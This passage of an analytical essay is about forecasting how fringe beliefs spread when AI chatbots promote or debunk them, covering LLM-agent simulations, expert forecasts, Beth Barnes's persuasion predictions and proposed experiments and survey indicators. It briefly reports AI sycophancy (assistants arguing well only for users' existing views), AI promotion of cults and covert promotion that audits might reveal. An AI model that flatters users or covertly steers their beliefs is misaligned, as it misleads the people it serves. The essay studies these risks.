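Baumann and Starnini came close to an ideal test with AI agents. They measured how agents responded to each post, varying the agent's number of contacts across 147 values and asking each version of the question 200 times. From those answers they correctly forecast how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, including the tipping points. When they ignored differences in the number of contacts, they underestimated how many initial sharers three of the four posts needed. The fourth, about gun rights, tipped one sparse network, contrary to the simplified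 forecast.

Researchers can't measure people this thoroughly, because people remember earlier questions and get tired of answering. The agents had no memory, and each one behaved in the network exactly as it had when questioned alone. Leaving out one relevant fact still spoiled the forecast, and whether the forecast was too high or too low depended on the post.

### Simulating people with language models

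Researchers can have a language model play each simulated person instead of giving that person a fixed threshold. The model gets a description of someone's age, work and opinions, perhaps with a memory of past events, and then talks to other simulated people. The output includes the conversations as well as the number of believers, so researchers could see how a theory changes as the simulated people retell it.

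Simulated conversations can look convincing even when the forecast is wrong. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 such studies. In 22, the main check was subjective, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable, and 15 used only subjective checks. They argue that a check should test the mechanism a simulation is meant to represent. For a fringe belief, that means comparing agents with people on how much each additional friend who holds the belief raises the chance of adopting it.

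Comparing a simulation with known results can mislead too, because the models were probably trained on text about them. One simulation in the review matched the finding that false political news spreads faster than other kinds of false news. Vosoughi's team had published that finding in 2018, so the agents may have reproduced it from their training data.

Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of recitation with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the offer is rejected, yet people often reject low offers as unfair. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting an offer, which made it worthwhile to refuse anything less. Only one of 12 models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Two moved their minimum part of the way toward 40, two moved it in the wrong direction,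 and three had no clear minimum. A forecast has to cover conditions that have not occurred before, so it needs agents that respond to new conditions.

The simulated agents may also spread beliefs too easily. Hitz and colleagues warn that simulations built on current language models may systematically overestimate contagion, because their agents usually needed less support from friends than people did. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed the crowd more than people do. But forecasters can't simply scale the results down, because a committed minority had a harder time swaying some of the models Bin Tareaf tested than it does swaying people.

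After 9,115 runs, Bin Tareaf concluded that simulated societies support "exploratory claims and no more". Only one result, that agents settle on a shared convention, held up when he changed the details of the set-up, and no result was reliable enough to carry over to people. Larger models may do better, but the same kinds of tests would have to show it.

Cost also limits these forecasts. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simple simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps. One run would have cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. With 100 million agents, it would have cost about $5 million, and a forecast near a tipping point needs many runs.

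For now, these simulations are better for finding possibilities than for estimating their likelihood. They could reveal an unexpected way for a belief to spread, which researchers could then test with people. The simulations are more reliable when the question is about AI agents themselves, as in Baumann and Starnini's study.

### Asking experts and AI forecasters

Forecasters can also use judgement to fill in what the models leave out. But when Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would survive outside an experiment, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

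The expert forecasters' answers for this one step in the chain differ by a factor of 60, which makes a large difference to a forecast. With the lowest answer, a month of YouTube adverts reaching 42 million people would win 21,000 votes. With the median answer it would win 294,000, and with the highest 1.26 million.

Researchers can also misjudge their own experiments. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in their covert group to encounter an argument about basic income. They had tested the instructions extensively, including by replaying participants' conversations to see how often the subject would come up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered such an argument.

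Forecasts also go out of date. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign adverts, but only ten months later *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reported that newer models were more persuasive than the adverts.

An older forecast gives a longer view. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from late 2021, the AI researcher Beth Barnes estimated the chance that three kinds of persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI could make broad plans over several months:

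- She gave 15% to an AI with an even chance of becoming the source a person trusted most, at least for a few days, even after a warning that it might lie.
- She gave 30% to a companion that could influence someone's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner.
- She gave 30% to an assistant that people trusted more than their friends on questions they couldn't check, and allowed to filter their news.

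Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". They are almost impossible to score because they concern what developers could build with about $100 million of effort, whether or not anyone builds it, and because they depend on when another, loosely defined ability arrives.

Her reasoning is easier to assess. She argued that human persuaders had too little time for one-to-one conversation, and that AI would remove this limit. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI's advantage over elite debaters disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. In her central scenario for five years ahead, assistants trained on user feedback would learn to make strong cases for what users already believed and weak ones for the other side. Research on sycophancy broadly supports this.

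Barnes was less successful in predicting how AI would persuade. She guessed that it would rely mostly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and feigned empathy, and would have little need for careful argument. But in later experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence were among the most persuasive. She also doubted that a short exchange with an untrusted source could easily change how people act on important matters. Short conversations with AI have since persuaded people to sign petitions and give to charity, but those are small acts, and most of the change in opinion faded within months.

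One of her predictions will be easy to check with a survey in late 2031. In her central scenario for ten years ahead, 1% of people have given money to a cult that uses AI to win followers, or regularly chat with an AI that promotes such a cult. She also counted sellers of fake cures who promote related conspiracy theories.

AI forecasters could answer such questions more cheaply than experts and update their answers every day. But any forecaster, human or AI, learns from seeing many predictions succeed or fail, and fringe beliefs rarely spread through a whole country. Forecasters would get more feedback from narrower questions with set dates, such as what share of people in a particular survey will say next year that the moon landings were staged, or how many of those people will say a chatbot convinced them.

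### When AIs argue on both sides

All these forecasts become harder when some AIs promote a belief and others correct it. Which side has the advantage depends on the audience.

Among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what they were willing to post. If that held more widely, it would take about three conversations promoting a theory to offset one debunking it.

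Correction can achieve much less among people who reject the theory, because few of them would be convinced anyway. Suppose a believing friend would convince 2% of them. A correcting AI could lower that by at most two percentage points. Suppose it halves the rate to 1%, while a promoting AI raises it to 10%, as in the earlier example. The belief would then spread more easily than with no AI once more than one person in nine used the promoting AI, even if everyone else used the correcting one.

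Because people choose which AI to use, a forecast also needs data on which assistants are used by people who hold a fringe belief or are wavering. An assistant that corrects such beliefs may be far more popular overall, yet these people may not use it.

Correction can still make a large difference when a belief is close to sustaining itself. Suppose $R$ is 0.9 and promoting AIs make each believer 20% more persuasive. $R$ rises to 1.08 and the belief keeps spreading. If correcting AIs also cut the time believers spend talking about the belief by a tenth, $R$ falls to 0.97. The belief eventually dies out, but each believer recruited from outside still leads to about 36 in total. If they cut that time by a quarter, the total is about five.

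The order of the conversations may matter too. Costello and colleagues found that a corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of an earlier one promoting a belief, but they did not test whether correcting people first protects them from later promotion. Many people will presumably hear a mainstream assistant's answer first, so this gap affects any forecast.

An AI that corrects people can also be wrong. Barnes worried that systems built to counter misinformation would end up much like systems built to persuade people of experts' positions. Such a system would help against most fringe beliefs, but it would also slow acceptance of any that turned out to be true, as continental drift did.

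### The missing experiment

The biggest unknown in these forecasts is how an AI's effect depends on what a person's friends believe. An experiment could measure this by randomly varying both the number of friends who endorse a claim and whether the person discusses it with an AI.

The simplest version is the survey suggested earlier, in which some people talk to an AI that promotes the claim and then everyone answers questions about hypothetical friends. In a more realistic version, researchers would recruit real groups of friends and show a persuasive article to none, one, two or three members of each group. Those who accepted its claim would tell the others, some of whom would then talk to the AI.

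Researchers could run the experiment with an invented claim, such as a scandal in the history of a fictional company. Nobody would already know a believer, the AI's training data would contain nothing about the claim, and the researchers could tell everyone the truth afterwards without leaving a harmful belief behind. But accepting the claim would carry less stigma than doubting the moon landings, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much people need their friends' approval before they adopt a fringe belief.

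The most useful people to study would be those with no friends who hold the belief and those with exactly one. In the earlier example, their results best distinguished an AI that persuades people by itself from one that strengthens a friend's case or has the same effect as another friend who believes.

This would take a large sample. If an AI raised adoption from 31% to 37% among people with two believing friends, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four levels of endorsement, each with and without the AI, would require about 8,000 people, twice as many as in Costello and colleagues' four experiments combined. Researchers could add a few more groups to vary the number of friends who say nothing, which would show whether people respond to the number of friends who believe or to the proportion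 who do.

A separate study could measure onward spread without promoting any fringe belief. Researchers would offer debunking conversations to a random half of a group of believers and then survey the friends of both halves. If belief also fell among friends of those who had the conversations, the size of the drop would help show how much each believer had been contributing to $R$.

### What to track in the meantime

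Surveys that follow the same people over time could give earlier warning than a count of believers, because researchers can ask new believers how they came to the belief. Records of chatbot use could provide much of the remaining information.

| Indicator | Source | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new believers who knew no other believer | Surveys | A rise would suggest that AI or other media are taking the place of friends |
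| Number of believing friends people had when they adopted the belief | Surveys | A fall would suggest lower thresholds |
| Share of new believers whom another believer convinced | Surveys | This is a rough estimate of $R$ |
| Share of believers who have told nobody | Surveys | Silent believers add nothing to $R$, but could speak up together |
| How often a theory comes up, and whether the user or the chatbot raises it | Usage logs | This measures reach |
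| How often the chatbot agrees, and whether the user returns to the subject | Usage logs | This measures sycophancy and how long interest lasts |
| Changes in answers to a fixed set of questions | Outside audits | A sudden change could reveal covert promotion |

None of these is conclusive alone. People may misremember who convinced them, and thresholds can seem lower than they were when people think about a subject more often. A new film might cause a rise in AI conversations about a theory.

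Changes in fringe beliefs are also hard to detect in ordinary polls. Researchers would need to survey about 42,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% between two separate polls. Yet in the earlier threshold example, a permanent addition of 0.4 percentage points was enough to tip the population.

Logs cover far more people, but the relevant conversations may be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the last week of September 2026. Single topics come up much less often. On Velez and colleagues' own service, 0.7% of conversations concerned the war in Iran, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. A conspiracy theory may come up even less often, so a company would have to search millions of conversations to follow one.

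Connecting what a chatbot told someone to what that person came to believe requires both chat logs and surveys. Velez and colleagues had both because their participants agreed to use the service and to answer regular surveys. A similar panel, with added questions about conspiracy theories and friends' beliefs, could collect most of the indicators in the table from the same people.
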